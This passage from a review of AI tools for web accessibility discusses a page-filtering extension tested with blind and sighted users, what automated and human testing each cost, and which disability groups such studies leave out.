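Six blind and six sighted people used the extension on Wikipedia, CNN and the site of H-E-B, a grocery chain, for tasks such as finding the cheapest low-sugar vanilla Greek yogurt. The blind participants' average time dropped from 211 seconds on the ordinary pages to 102 with the extension. The sighted participants' average dropped from 107 seconds to 84, a difference small enough to be chance. Blind participants took about twice as long as sighted participants on the ordinary pages and about 1.2 times as long with the extension. Five of the six blind participants wanted to use it again.

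The researchers had processed the pages for these tasks in advance. In a separate trial on 20 popular sites, the extension took about 11 seconds and cost about 10 cents per page, so most of the gain should remain on tasks that involve only a few pages.

The extension sometimes kept a paragraph but hid its heading, which confused people. It also left some irrelevant banners in place. One blind participant found the method "sort of unnerving, because I know I'm missing on something". Four of the six compared the filtered page with the original and found that the important content was still there.

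The worry is still reasonable. If a shopper asked the extension for the wool shop's delivery charge, the model might well hide the "About us" link, because nothing in its name suggests delivery. The assistant in *From Struggle to Success* is safer in this respect, since it gives advice and doesn't change the page.

### What each method costs

Automated methods take little time and money to run once someone has built and validated them. A11yLTLNav needs half an hour of computing per site and no language model, while the agent that Ge and colleagues compared it with took over nine hours and cost about $2 per site. Wanscher and colleagues estimate that automatic checks cut model evaluation from weeks of manual scoring to hours.

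Tests with people cost less in participant payments than their reputation suggests. Yu and colleagues paid $25 an hour for sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, or $375 to about $560 for 15 testers. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues paid 12 people $40 each, or $480. Staff time is the larger expense, because researchers have to recruit people, sit with each one and analyze the recordings, which nobody could repeat after every change to a site.

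A small test is enough to detect a large effect. If six people out of six are faster on a repaired page, chance alone would make all six faster or all six slower only about 3% of the time. It can easily miss rare harms, though. If a repair shuts out one user in twenty, there is a 46% chance that none of 15 testers will be affected.

### Who the tests leave out

| Method | Human work | Who benefits least |
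|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Experts to validate it, then none per page | Sighted keyboard users, and people who struggle with layout or complexity |
| Keyboard exploration | Reviewers to confirm its reports | Magnifier and voice control users, people with cognitive disabilities |
| Tests with people | An hour or more per tester | Anyone unlike the testers |

The testers were nearly all blind. Every screen reader user in the *Task Mode* study was totally blind, and five of the six rated themselves expert web users. Only one of the 15 people who tried the Mercari pages had more than light perception. The participants listed in Aljedaani and Mollik's review of 33 studies include blind, low-vision and a few deaf or hard-of-hearing people, but no group with motor or cognitive disabilities. Six of those studies nevertheless dealt with cognitive problems such as overloaded pages or long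 unbroken text.

Because of these gaps, testing can miss harms as well as benefits. Filtering a page might help someone who has trouble concentrating, but nobody with such a disability tried it. A shopper with low vision who can still make out pictures would lose them on the rewritten Mercari page. GPT-4o also gave that page's "Add to Cart" button the accessible name "Add item to cart". A blind tester would hear nothing wrong with that name, but Niko's command "click Add to Cart" may no longer work.
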